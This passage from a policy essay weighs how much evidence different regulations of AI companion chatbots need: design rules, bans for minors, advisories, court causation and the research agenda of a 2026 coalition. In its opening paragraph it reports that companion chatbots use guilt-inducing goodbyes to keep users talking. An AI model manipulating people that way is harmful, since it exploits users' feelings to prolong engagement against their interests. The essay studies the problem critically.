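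**A design rule** requires narrower proof. To forbid guilt-inducing goodbyes, a regulator needs to show only that they do more harm than ordinary goodbyes, not that AI companions make people lonely. De Freitas and colleagues have already shown that such appeals keep people talking, and users would lose little if the rule proved unnecessary. Such rules should probably cover general-purpose chatbots too. Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* describes a workshop, attended by a World Health Organization specialist, that called for a proportionate response covering all generative AI, not only products meant for mental health.

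**A ban for minors** should require more evidence, since it removes any benefits along with the harm and may send teenagers to apps with weaker safeguards. Yet there is the least evidence about minors, because the trials have mostly recruited adults. The legal standard can also vary widely. The US Supreme Court required proof of a direct causal link in the case on violent games, but in 2025 it upheld age checks for pornography in Texas under a less demanding test. It hasn't decided how far a chatbot's replies count as protected speech.

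Advice can rest on less evidence than a ban. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found that most of the safeguards in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed, and recommended that nobody under 18 use the product. A failed safeguard is a good reason for caution, even though it doesn't show how many teenagers have been harmed.

**A court finding of cause** concerns one person. In an American civil case, the family usually has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm. If a product multiplies the risk of an outcome by RR, the share of cases among its users that wouldn't have happened without it is

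(RR − 1) ÷ RR

The probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness can be estimated from the risk ratio, RR, as (RR − 1)/RR. A risk ratio of 9 gives 89%, so a smoker with lung cancer has a strong case. A ratio of 1.5 gives 33%, and some American courts have used a ratio of 2, or 50%, as a threshold. The formula can understate a product's role if the product makes an illness develop earlier than it would have anyway. Transcripts may also persuade a jury when the average risk is small or unknown, but a family's victory wouldn't show that the product is dangerous for most users.

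### Acting early or waiting

Supporters of precaution argue that people can be harmed while regulators wait for proof. American cigarette packets carried no warning until 16 years after Doll and Hill published their hospital study, and millions of people took up smoking in the meantime. Some harms from chatbots, such as suicide, are irreversible. Companies also hold most of the relevant records, so if regulators wait for firm proof, a company can benefit from keeping those records private. In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, called for warning labels on social media, writing that doctors can't wait for perfect information in an emergency.

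But even a warning can do damage. In 2004, American regulators ordered a prominent warning on antidepressants because about 4% of young people taking them in pooled trials had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide. Christine Lu and her colleagues later found that antidepressant use among teenagers fell sharply after the warnings and news coverage, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and the dispute continues. The warning rested on randomized trials, which are better evidence than anyone has about AI companions and suicide, yet it may have put off people whom treatment would have helped. A frightening label on a chatbot could drive away someone with no one else to talk to.

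Acting early is easier to justify for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse than for a broad ban. Legislators could also write rules that produce evidence. For example, if companies had to introduce break reminders for a randomly chosen half of users six months before the other half, researchers could compare the two groups. The rule could then expire unless the reminders had helped.

### What the Coalition agreed to study

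Some researchers and campaigners now want to organise this work together. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the participants agreed on seven areas where research is urgent:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths,
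- thinking and learning,
- relationships and attachment,
- identity and control of emotions,
- overreliance and dependence,
- information and how people come to believe it,
- the development of children and adolescents.

They also agreed to share research infrastructure, coordinate funding opportunities and keep a "living literature review", updated as results come in. Policy, legal and public health organisations promised to work with academic psychologists on ways to test chatbot safety. Murthy argued in a speech at the conference that research and policy must move faster together than they did on social media.

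Shared infrastructure could make triangulation much easier, for instance if teams in different countries used the same questionnaires and recorded model versions in the same way. But the Coalition isn't neutral, because its founders include campaign groups such as Fairplay and the Center for Humane Technology, and it plans to offer public relations support to both research teams and policy groups. In February, Fairplay (2026) announced what appears to be the same body under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. None of the seven areas is specifically about benefits, although researchers could study benefits within several of them.

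Campaigners can ask good questions, and technology companies have their own interests. But a group looking for harm may notice and publicise mainly the studies that find it, as happened in research on violent games. The Coalition could guard against this by preregistering its studies and agreeing with sceptics on the smallest effect that matters.
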